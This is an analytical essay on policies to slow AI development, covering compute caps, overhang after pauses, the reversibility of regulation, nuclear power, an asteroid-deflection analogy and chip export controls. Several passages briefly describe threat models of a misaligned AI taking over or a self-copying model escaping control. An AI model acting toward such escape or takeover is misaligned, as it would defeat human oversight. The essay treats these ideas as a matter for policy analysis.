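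Suppose a measure lengthens the doubling time from four months to five, a 20% cut in pace. Going from 16 hours to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.4 doublings. That is 13.5 months at the faster pace and 16.9 at the slower one, a delay of 3.4 months. A delay this small would be hard to confirm, because METR said in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

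METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), notes that long-range forecasts are much more sensitive to the doubling rate than to constant factors. The same is true of slowdowns. A measure that halved the time horizon of every new model but left the doubling time at four months would delay progress by four months in total. Lengthening the doubling time to five months would add a month of delay with every doubling.

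### How fast the inputs are growing

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of these growth rates. The compute used to train notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, though there is little data on models released after 2024. The world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, and the staff of frontier developers grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025.

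Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. Cunningham and colleagues report figures from 1.5-fold a year for training small models to tenfold a year for everything that goes into training. The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. Researchers have to infer algorithmic progress from a small number of models whose training compute is often unknown. They also disagree about how much of that progress comes from better training data.

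This uncertainty matters less if algorithmic progress depends on compute, and there is some evidence that it does. Ho describes experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP, but 26 times as efficient in a run 30 times larger. Part of the apparent progress from new algorithms may therefore come from a few old ones whose advantage grows as companies build bigger models. A cap on training compute would slow that part too.

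The study extrapolates across five orders of magnitude from experiments that were tiny by frontier standards. Gains from better data may also depend less on scale. Ho points out that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and he thinks data better explains that improvement.

Compute growth may also slow without any policy. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will proceed in smaller steps as costs rise, and that larger projects will take longer to complete. If so, a cap that allows fourfold growth could have no effect, because compute would have grown more slowly than that anyway.

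### From a cut in compute to a cut in pace

Halving a company's research compute doesn't halve its research, because its researchers still have their ideas and will drop the least useful experiments first. Economists often describe this with a power law:

research output ∝ compute^α

If research output rises with the square root of compute (α = 0.5), halving compute reduces output to 0.5^0.5 ≈ 71% of its earlier level, so research slows by about 29%.

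Nobody has measured α directly inside a frontier developer. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), infer it from spending. If a company divides its budget sensibly and pays market prices, the share it spends on compute shows how strongly its research effort responds to compute. They guess that this share is between 59% and 75%, and use 0.67 for α.

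| Value of α | Slowdown in research if compute halves | Cut in compute needed to slow research by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (square root) | 29% | 36% |
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 37% | 28% |
| 1 (output proportional to compute) | 50% | 20% |

A constant α may be wrong for large cuts. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily companies can replace compute with researchers. The result depends on how large useful experiments must be. If small ones are good enough, researchers can easily replace compute, and a company could partly offset a compute cap by hiring. If they must be about as large as frontier training runs, companies need both compute and researchers in proportion, and hiring can't make up for a shortage of compute. The data don't yet show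 which is right, and the two cases support very different policies.

The 29% slowdown also wouldn't last if compute kept growing at its old rate from the lower level. In the standard economic model of research, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. A company that has fallen behind has easier improvements left to make, so its rate of progress recovers. If its compute grows 3.3-fold a year, halving it once puts the company about seven months behind, and the gap stays that size. To keep adding delay, a measure has to slow compute growth.

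In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, the time horizon depends on effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments that use compute, and over the long run they improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. Since both compute and the time horizon grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute. Halving the growth rate of R&D compute would therefore halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

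Under this model, the rule limiting compute to fourfold growth would lengthen a four-month doubling time to about 4.6 months. Lengthening it to five months would require limiting compute to about 3.6-fold growth.

They checked part of the model on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same methods. In both families, the time horizon rose with training compute at a similar, fairly constant rate on a logarithmic scale. They don't consider this decisive, because it covers only two families and the largest models showed signs of diminishing returns.

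The main version of the model leaves out human researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues include them, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. This calculation uses 0.67 as the weight on researchers, but Ho and Whitfill, the source of that figure, applied it to compute. Swapping the two weights changes the result by only a few percentage points.

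Whitfill and colleagues also estimated what would happen if compute growth slowed after about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending plans implied. AI would then complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. These dates rest on the old seven-month doubling time and now look too late. But they show that more distant milestones are delayed more, and a natural slowdown on this scale would matter far more than a 10% measure.

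### If AI speeds up its own development

Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute will always limit research, so their model rules out an explosion driven by software alone. Estimates of AI R&D feedback test that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and compute. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

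return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They set the first quantity at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and find that the third quantity is about 6.5. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index must then raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. One point is the gap between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

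To see how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still unclear. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, a gain of 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true value is probably further below the threshold. They also think the value is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

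The conclusion that the threshold is still some way off depends on the weakest number in the calculation. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, and nothing else changes, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% estimate. If AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below both thresholds.

Ho and Whitfill's method gives a more sceptical answer. They define the return to research as the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles, and their estimates fall on both sides of 1. Adjusting for the compute that AI researchers would still need for experiments divides the return by three and puts every estimate below 1. With their figures for OpenAI, the return is about 0.95 before this adjustment and 0.3 after it. Even tenfold algorithmic progress would raise the adjusted return to only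 about 0.7. But the adjustment depends on the same α of 0.67, so it is no more certain than the rest.

The research organisation Forethought is more inclined to expect an explosion. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. AI researchers interviewed for its *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* thought that abundant AI labour might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, though they were very unsure. In August 2025, METR surveyed eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, and both groups were more doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert saw a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster 8%. The survey predates much of the recent evidence on AI coding.

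The delay formula still holds with this kind of feedback, but T is shorter. If AI triples the pace, three years of progress takes one year, and a 20% slowdown adds three months instead of nine. At the speeds the interviewed researchers suggested, a year of today's progress would take between 18 days and six months, and a 20% slowdown would add between five days and six weeks.

If AI had tripled the pace of progress, holding it to its old speed would require a cut of 67%, or 95% if AI had made progress 20 times faster. A mild measure would have to become severe to make cuts that large.

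A limit on compute would become more effective as AI took over research. The AI systems doing the research would run on the same chips as the experiments, so halving a company's compute would leave it with fewer researchers as well as fewer experiments. In the table above, α would move closer to 1. But the remaining AI researchers would be as capable as before, and the company could assign them to whatever work needed the least compute.

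### Starting early and slowing late

The formula favours starting early, because a slowdown adds delay for as long as it lasts. But much of that delay can fall outside the critical window. In the earlier example, where AI would enter the window in three years and leave it in four, three slowdowns compare as follows:

| Measure | Total delay when AI leaves the window | Extra time inside the window |
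|---|---|---|
| 20% slower from today | 12 months | 3 months |
| 20% slower from the start of the window | 3 months | 3 months |
| 50% slower from the start of the window | 12 months | 12 months |

The 50% slowdown causes the same total delay as the early 20% slowdown but adds four times as much time in the window. This depends on governments recognising the window when it opens and being able to impose a slowdown that large.

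The early slowdown adds nine months before the window. That time still helps with preparations that don't depend on more capable AI, such as passing laws or building the monitoring equipment an international agreement would need.

Limits on research also take time to work. Discoveries take time to reach finished models, and Whitfill and colleagues estimate that when compute growth changes, algorithmic progress takes months to get even halfway to its new rate. A cap on research compute that starts at the beginning of a one-year window could have little effect for the first six months, so it would need to start at least several months earlier.

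## What happens when a measure is lifted, and what cannot be undone?

Some of the delay that a measure causes can disappear once the government lifts it, because an overhang can make progress faster than normal for a while. The calculations so far mostly assumed that progress returns straight to its normal speed. How much of the delay lasts depends on the size of the overhang and how quickly companies can use it.

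### How an overhang builds up

Suppose a government bans any training run larger than today's largest. While the ban lasts, faster chips and algorithms that need less compute make the forbidden models cheaper to train. When the ban ends, companies can skip the steps they missed and go straight to a much larger run, and felipecalerof expects the prospect of a bigger jump in capability to attract more money for it. Capabilities then rise faster than they would have without the ban, until companies have taken full advantage of the improvements that accumulated during it.

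If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a given capability takes 1/gᵗ as much compute to reach. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60, and Ho's best guess is 10.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Cheaper after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.7× | 3× | 9× |
| 6× | 2.4× | 6× | 36× |
| 10× | 3.2× | 10× | 100× |
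| 60× | 7.7× | 60× | 3,600× |

The supply of compute would also grow during a ban. If algorithms improve threefold a year and computing capacity grows 3.3-fold, effective compute grows about tenfold a year. After a six-month ban, companies could therefore have about three times as much effective compute as they had used before it, equal to six months of normal progress. If they could use all of it on the first day, capabilities would immediately reach the level expected without a ban. felipecalerof expects them to recover only partly.

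Even a partial recovery can do harm if it comes at the wrong time. If development runs at 1.5 times the normal pace during a critical window that would normally last 12 months, AI would pass through the window in eight. Such a speed-up is more likely after a long or severe restriction, because the backlog is larger, and less likely if the restriction ends well before the window, because companies may have used up the backlog by then.

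A pause with this effect could still be worthwhile. In the example, it gains six months early on and loses four months inside the window, so it is a net benefit only if a month inside the window is worth less than 1.5 early months.

### A pause compared with a rising cap

Raising a cap while it is in force reduces the jump in progress when it is lifted. The table compares a full pause with a cap that holds progress to 80% of its normal pace. It assumes that effective compute would grow tenfold a year without rules and that chips and algorithms keep improving at full speed under either measure.

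| Time in force | Overhang under a pause | Overhang under the 80% cap |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months of progress (3.2×) | 1.2 months (1.3×) |
| 12 months | 12 months (10×) | 2.4 months (1.6×) |
| 30 months | 30 months (316×) | 6 months (3.2×) |

The cap builds up both overhang and delay at a fifth of the rate of a pause. After 30 months, it has delayed progress by six months and left the same overhang as a six-month pause. A mild measure therefore doesn't reduce the overhang for a given amount of delay, but it is easier to end smoothly, because the government can let the cap rise a little faster than normal until companies have caught up. Releasing six months of progress over two years would require progress at 1.25 times the normal pace. A government could end a pause in the same way by replacing it with a cap.

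A growing overhang also makes a measure harder to enforce while it lasts. felipecalerof points out that as breaking through a ceiling on capabilities gets cheaper, more companies and countries can afford to do it, and they gain a bigger jump if they do. If the first model above a fixed ceiling would initially cost $1 billion to train and algorithms improve threefold a year, it would cost about $110 million after two years and $12 million after four, even without better chips. At sixfold a year, the cost would fall to about $28 million and then to less than $1 million. A regulator who began by watching a handful of companies might eventually have to watch thousands.

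Under a rising cap, enforcement would get harder far more slowly than under a pause, because the ceiling rises too. Under the 80% cap in the table, the effective compute that companies may use grows about 6.3-fold a year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the physical compute needed to exceed the ceiling would about double each year. The world's supply of compute would still grow faster than that, so enforcement would still get harder over time.

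If the overhang became too large to control, felipecalerof thinks a government would have to loosen the measure or restrict the inputs. It might have to stop companies from building chip factories, or tell academics and startups what they may research. These restrictions would be much more costly and intrusive than the original measure.

### Would AI really catch up?

There is little historical evidence of such rebounds. Heninger (2023), in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, such as a war or a law, followed by rapid catch-up. Only the land speed record came close. Progress stopped in 1939 with the Second World War, and apart from a new record in 1947, little happened until 1963, when a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. Two years of very rapid progress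 followed. Engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime. Even so, the record didn't quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again.

Progress in optical cables paused and then rebounded in a way that looks much more like an overhang, but the cause was technical. The next generation of cables needed three design changes at once, whereas most earlier generations had needed one. Prohibition in the United States is closer to a policy pause, since the government banned alcohol in 1920 and lifted the ban in 1933. People drank less after the ban than before it, which is not what we would expect if 13 years of industrial progress had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper.

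A reader's comment on the blog of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, suggests that a pause could affect AI differently from many other technologies. Those technologies advance mainly through research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which would keep getting cheaper.

How much cheaper chips would get depends partly on demand from AI companies. Cars built for the land speed record were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so a break in record attempts had no effect on engine design. Heninger notes that AI, by contrast, is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's specialised AI chips. A long ban on AI development would remove some of the reason to improve them. A mild measure would have less of this effect, because companies would keep buying chips to serve their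 customers.

Companies also need chips to catch up. If a restriction led them to cancel data centres, better chip designs would be of little use until factories had made the chips and builders had finished data centres to house them. Suppose companies' compute stopped growing during a six-month ban while algorithms improved threefold a year. The backlog would then equal about three months of normal progress instead of six. If the ban also halved the pace of algorithmic progress by preventing experiments, the backlog would equal only about six weeks.

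The details of a measure therefore affect both how easily it can be undone and how much of the delay lasts. The AI Futures Project's 70% minimum for outside customers would be easy to undo because companies would keep their chips, but keeping them could also mean that more of the delay disappears once the minimum is lifted.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Grace's essay partly because of overhang. He argued that if dangerous AI arrives later, there will be more compute and more efficient algorithms, which would make it easier for a misaligned system to take over. He also expected restrictions to fall hardest on cautious companies. Public pressure might lead to limits on companies that say they are building human-level AI and employ safety teams, but not on companies that dismiss the danger and claim to be building ordinary tools.

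Critics of Shah's first objection reply that delay is the direct effect of a slowdown and overhang is a side effect, so anyone who thinks the side effect is larger should show this for a particular proposal. They also point out that AI progress is itself driving a large expansion of chip production, so developing AI at full speed adds to the compute that a dangerous system could use. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because algorithms could still improve during a slowdown. Shah's second objection is weaker against a compute limit that applies regardless of what a company says it is building, though such a limit wouldn't restrain careless companies in countries that hadn't adopted it.

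### Can a government undo the rule?

Supporters who call a measure reversible may mean that a government can withdraw the rule, that progress can return to its old path, or that the world can end up as it would have been without the rule. A measure may be reversible in one sense but not the others.

Governments generally find it easier to pass a regulation than to repeal it, a tendency called the "regulatory ratchet". Heninger attributes it to incentives. Legislatures and agencies have a mandate to respond to new problems, but little reason to work on repeals. The coalition that won a temporary ban will usually still exist when the ban is due to end, and by then it only has to defend the status quo. The industry that opposes the ban may have lost money and influence in the meantime. If the measure is a tax, governments also come to rely on the revenue, which gives them another reason to keep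 it.

When restrictions do end, some regulation often remains. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary stop to experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar, California, replaced the stop with strict guidelines the next year. Authorities have since relaxed some guidelines, but Heninger notes that regulation remains stricter than it was before the stop.

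A government can try to keep a measure from outliving its purpose by writing an expiry or review clause into the rule. An expiry clause, also called a sunset clause, ends the rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires officials to reconsider the rule by a set date, but the rule stays in force if they do nothing. An expiry clause therefore gives much stronger protection. Such clauses are uncommon, however, and the coalition behind a temporary ban will probably press to extend it.

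An expiry date releases the overhang on a set day, regardless of how dangerous AI has become. Companies that know the day in advance can have chips, data and designs ready for it. One solution would be to let the government's power to tighten the cap expire after, say, five years, and then raise the cap itself to normal levels over another year or two. The legislature could renew the power at any point if the evidence justified it.

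The ratchet also makes overhang less of a worry, because a restriction that stays in force never releases its overhang all at once. The more likely a slowdown is to become permanent, the less likely it is to end in a dangerous rush, though opponents may object on either ground.

### The case of nuclear power

American nuclear power is a useful test of whether slowdown measures are easy to undo. According to Heninger, reactors were getting steadily cheaper to build in the 1960s, but construction costs rose dramatically after safety regulation increased.

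Advocates of nuclear power think that more reasonable regulation could make reactors about ten times cheaper, returning costs to roughly their 1960s level. If overhang worked as some people fear it would for AI, they should instead expect costs to fall to where the 1960s trend would have taken them by now, a million times below today's. Heninger accepts that the trend probably wouldn't have lasted that long, and the figure of a million means very little because it rests on data from 1963 to 1966. But even these advocates don't expect the industry to make up for the lost decades.

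The case is evidence against easy reversal in all three senses. The stricter rules have lasted for half a century, and construction costs have not returned to their old path. Winter and Bullock emphasise the third loss, the deaths from air pollution that more nuclear power might have prevented. The slowdown also came from a gradual build-up of safety requirements, not from one decision to stop, so a gradual measure is not necessarily reversible.

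The political lesson applies fairly well to AI, because an AI regulator would face similar incentives to keep old rules and add new ones. The lesson about pace applies less well. Building reactors cheaply takes experienced crews and specialised suppliers, which disappear when orders stop. But much of what AI companies know is in code, papers and trained models, which they can store and copy. Heninger expects that investors and talented people would leave AI during a long ban, and that the people would return more slowly than the money. A 10 or 20% slowdown would give them much less reason to leave.

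Reactor builders also faced rising interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand in the 1970s, so the case probably overstates what safety rules did by themselves. The rules that slowed power stations did not stop governments from building nuclear weapons. A slowdown that exempted military AI could likewise give up many of the benefits while leaving some of the worst dangers in place.

### Permanent effects of slowing and of not slowing

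A measure that is easy to repeal can still do permanent harm. If Chinese companies caught up with American ones during a slowdown, lifting the measure wouldn't restore the American lead, and American companies would have to win it back. Faster progress afterwards also can't help people who died before a treatment arrived.

Development at full speed has permanent effects too. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, asks whether governments that later decided to restrain AI would still be able to. He has in mind a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues drafted, but he argues that slowing AI, or steering it in a safer direction, requires largely the same infrastructure as halting it. In either case, a government has to find the chips and check how people use them. His paper is therefore also relevant to mild measures that depend on strong verification, though less so to liability laws or reporting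 requirements.

He describes 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily anyone could reverse each of them:

| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods that need less training compute; the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; the release of AI that can survive and spread without human help |
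| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; dependence on AI and public support for it; a more divided world |
| Reversible | Successful tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

These ratings are judgements, and some categories overlap, but the pattern is clear. Political obstacles are often reversible, while the spread of knowledge and software almost never is.

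Most AI computing power is currently in relatively few large data centres, but Barnett worries about the rest. Smuggled chips leave no sales records, governments that expect a ban may stockpile chips beforehand, and perhaps no country would want foreign inspectors in its military data centres. Even if most chips stayed easy to find, enough could be hidden to carry out a dangerous training run.

Better ways of training a model across many small sites would make those chips more useful. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, monitoring smaller clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers. Each step would intrude further on ordinary users. All of them would fail if algorithms improved enough for one consumer graphics chip to train a dangerous model.

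Barnett regards the creation of a dangerous model as a particularly important threshold. He counts a model as dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, help build another model that could, or do either after someone modified it. Training a frontier model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few, so governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Deleting the model wouldn't solve the problem, because training leaves copies on many chips and no known method can prove to a rival country that every copy has been deleted. The largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

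A published model would be even harder to contain, and a dangerous one that could copy itself to new computers might be impossible to control. Barnett cites a RAND report on countermeasures as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. He thinks even these might fail, partly because some data centres are shielded against the pulses.

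Political changes could also rule out restraint. As businesses, armies and ordinary people come to depend on AI, they will see more to lose from restraint, and AI companies will have more money to lobby against it. A war between the United States and China could make an agreement impossible for years. But Barnett sees a hopeful precedent in the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. He also thinks that letting people keep using existing safe models would make restraint easier to accept.

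Nobody can say exactly when any of these developments would make restraint impossible. There is no agreed number of untracked chips, for example, beyond which it would be. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear warning. The argument is reasonable, but alone it sets no limit on how early they should act or how much they should spend.

His recommendations are fairly modest. Governments would look for existing stocks of chips, crack down on smuggling and require new chips to report their location through a tamper-resistant mechanism. They would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment so that production stays concentrated, and fund ways to tell training from inference without seeing everything a company does. Developers would have to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and stocks of chips, perhaps with resident inspectors like those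 at American nuclear plants. The United States and China could begin by telling each other where their main data centres are.

Barnett thinks these steps would have relatively minor downsides, though one has an obvious drawback. He would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and have them rent computing power remotely instead. This would make chips easier to track, but it would also make small companies and universities more dependent on a few cloud providers, which gives people who worry about concentrated power a reason to object.

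None of these measures would slow AI by itself. They keep restraint possible, but they wouldn't stop algorithms from improving or prevent a company from training a dangerous model. Only restraint can postpone those events, and Barnett rates both as almost impossible to reverse. Continuing at full speed may therefore be harder to reverse than slowing down, even though it involves no new rule. A 10% slowdown would postpone a dangerous model by only months, so it would do little to keep restraint possible unless governments used those months to put the monitoring in place.

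## How does AI differ from an asteroid, which a small steady push can deflect?

A small, steady push can deflect an asteroid if it starts early enough. The gravity tractor, a proposed spacecraft, would do this without touching the asteroid. The design relies on the asteroid following a known path and not reacting to the pull, on one agency being able to do the pulling, and on years of warning. AI development fits none of these conditions well, but unlike an asteroid, it is something people can decide to stop.

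### How a gravity tractor works

Lu and Love, then at NASA, described the spacecraft in their 2005 paper *A Gravitational Tractor for Towing Asteroids*. It would hover above the asteroid, with its engines pushing just hard enough to balance the gravity between them, and that gravity would slowly pull the asteroid along. Landing on the asteroid and pushing it would be harder, because asteroids spin and their surfaces are probably too rough and loose to hold an engine in place.

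In Lu and Love's example, a 20-ton spacecraft hovers 50 metres above an asteroid 200 metres across. It needs about 1 newton of thrust, roughly the weight of an apple. The asteroid's acceleration depends on the spacecraft's mass m, its distance d from the asteroid's centre and the gravitational constant G:

a = Gm / d²

A year of towing changes the asteroid's speed by about 1.9 millimetres per second. While the pull lasts, the displacement grows with the square of time:

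displacement = ½ × a × t²

This gives a shift of about 30 kilometres after one year and 120 after two. When the towing stops, the asteroid keeps drifting at its new speed because nothing slows it down. For an asteroid orbiting the Sun, the shift grows roughly three times as fast as this calculation suggests, because a change in speed also changes how long each orbit takes.

Such small changes are enough because the Earth is moving too. It travels its own width in about seven minutes, so an asteroid that arrives a few minutes early or late can miss it.

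Lu and Love estimate that the change in speed needed to deflect an asteroid, in metres per second, averages about 0.035 divided by the years of warning. With 20 years from the start of towing to impact, their spacecraft would need to tow the asteroid for just under a year. With ten years, it would need to tow for about two. With less than about six years, it couldn't move the asteroid far enough even by towing until impact, because the last years of towing would have too little time to take effect.

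Starting early can matter even more if the asteroid will first pass close to the Earth, since the planet's gravity magnifies any earlier change in its path. In 2006, the asteroid Apophis seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2036, after a close pass in 2029. In *Threat Mitigation*, Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues calculated that a one-ton tractor could prevent the impact by towing the asteroid for 20 days before the close pass. After the pass, the necessary change in speed would be about 30,000 times larger.

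The tractor would also carry a radio transponder, so controllers could track the asteroid's orbit throughout. If they learned on arrival that the asteroid was going to miss Earth, they could decide not to tow it. They could also extend the towing if it had too little effect, whereas a collision or explosion delivers a single push that nobody can adjust.

According to *Ion Beam Shepherd for Asteroid Deflection* (2011), a gravity tractor has to be very heavy because it uses its own mass to pull the asteroid, and a beam of ions aimed at the asteroid would be more efficient. The paper also notes that a tractor could work alongside less accurate methods. Similarly, a gradual measure could follow a pause in AI development.

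### A delayed asteroid misses, but delayed AI still arrives

Writers on AI have used asteroids to argue about how seriously people should take the danger. Tegmark (2023), in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, imagines that half of all astronomers give an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction. He argues that people would presumably rush to deflect it, yet they met a similar survey result from AI researchers with denial and mockery. His comparison is about urgency, while the gravity tractor only illustrates what a weak force can achieve, and its analogy with AI fails in an important respect.

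An asteroid delayed by a few minutes misses the Earth, which has moved out of its path by then. Delaying AI by a year doesn't stop it from arriving, so the delay helps only if people use it to prepare.

The delay to AI also grows in proportion to how long a slowdown lasts, whereas the deflection of a steadily towed asteroid grows with the square of the time. An asteroid towed for one year keeps drifting further off course for the next 19, but the delay to AI stops growing once the government lifts the measure, and overhang may then reduce it. A weak push on AI therefore has to continue for much longer.

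Slowing AI too much would also deprive people of its benefits. An objection to *Introducing Open Asteroid Impact*, a satire that likens AI companies to asteroid miners, is that bringing minerals to Earth would do little for human welfare, while AI could transform medicine and make people far richer. Many people would object to delaying AI for twice as long as necessary, whereas almost nobody would object to pushing an asteroid twice as far as necessary.

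### An uncertain path and a short warning

Asteroid forecasts are less certain than the comparison suggests. Schweickart and colleagues expected that even if Apophis were on course to hit Earth, years of tracking would show at most a 1-in-125 chance of impact by the time a mission had to launch, and officials would have to approve the mission anyway. Uncertainty alone is therefore a poor reason to wait before slowing AI.

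Astronomers can estimate the error in an asteroid's predicted path and roughly how much further tracking will reduce it. No equation gives AI's capabilities in a particular year, and experts disagree about which capabilities would be dangerous. A gravity tractor's controllers also know which direction to pull, whereas a badly designed AI measure could increase the danger, for example by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

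The warning may be short as well. The AI Futures Project's staff put their threshold for aggressive slowing between 2027 and 2030. Lu and Love's spacecraft would be useless with so little warning. A government has more options than the spacecraft's controllers, who can't make it heavier in flight. The government could strengthen its measures, but they would then no longer be a small push.

Correcting course midway is also harder with AI. A transponder gives controllers an independent reading of the asteroid's position. A regulator's nearest equivalents are capability tests and records of compute use, both of which depend on the cooperation of the companies the regulator is trying to slow.

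### How developers adapt

The clearest evidence on how developers react to restrictions comes from American export controls, which have limited China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. These controls are an imperfect guide to a domestic slowdown. They restrain companies in another country whose government wants them to succeed, so evasion is probably more common than it would be under a domestic law. But chips are physical objects from a few suppliers, which makes them easier to control than research inside a company.

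*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia adapted to the first US chip restrictions by developing the H800, a compliant chip for the Chinese market, which DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1. *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (The Straits Times) and *China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* (Hindustan Times) describe later workarounds.

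| What Washington restricted | How companies adapted | Washington's next step |
|---|---|---|
| Chips above a performance threshold (2022) | Nvidia sold a chip that complied with the rules | Further limits in 2023 and 2024 |
| Sales to companies in China (2022) | Chinese companies ordered through overseas affiliates | A ban on such orders in 2023 |
| Orders through affiliates (2023) | Chinese companies rented chips in South-east Asian data centres | A licence requirement for large rentals in November 2026 |
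| Large rentals outside the United States (2026) | Chinese companies are exploring American and European data centres, through local firms without obvious ties to China | None so far |

About three years passed between the ban on affiliate orders and the rule on rentals. Officials could adjust the controls throughout, but they did so much more slowly than companies found ways around them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains why this keeps happening. The controls work only if officials can check who uses a chip after its sale, detect shipments through third countries, and stop companies from renting equivalent computing power or combining many weaker chips, but the controls don't give officials any of these abilities. Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, already links large numbers of weaker chips into systems that rival some of Nvidia's.

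Companies could also evade the rental rule by mislabelling what they use the chips for. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, the rule requires a licence when an overseas data centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 760 Nvidia H100 chips, but it exempts compute used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose videos for users. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, the Malaysian state with most of this rented capacity, earns 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Officials will have to work out whether that customer is using the chips to recommend videos or to train language models.

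Developers can also make up for scarce chips with better algorithms. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Chinese companies are adapting to hardware limits this way instead of being held back by them. Jin and colleagues find that after the 2022 controls, Chinese research shifted towards methods that need less compute, such as compressing models.

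Better algorithms offset a limit on compute only if nobody would have found them without the shortage. The rule described earlier holds compute growth to fourfold a year instead of fivefold. If algorithms would improve threefold a year anyway, they would have to improve 3.75-fold to cancel the rule's effect. Any improvement that a restricted company publishes also helps its unrestricted rivals. Adaptation can therefore weaken a limit without making it pointless.

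### How much have the controls slowed China?

The controls have left Chinese companies short of compute. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, David Feith cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that Huawei's weakness is evidence that the controls work. It calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

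Chinese companies report the shortage themselves. In The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*, Tencent's president said the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and could make a future model take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data-centre plans. Executives have some reason to blame Washington for slow progress, but their statements are more credible because they were giving investors bad news about their own companies.

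The shortage's effect on the models themselves is less clear. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) credited the controls with giving the United States a commanding lead in key areas, but left open whether it would last. By Parrack's figure, the United States has nine times as much compute as China, yet the AI Futures Project puts its lead in capabilities at only four to eight months. Without the controls, that lead might be smaller or China might be ahead, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

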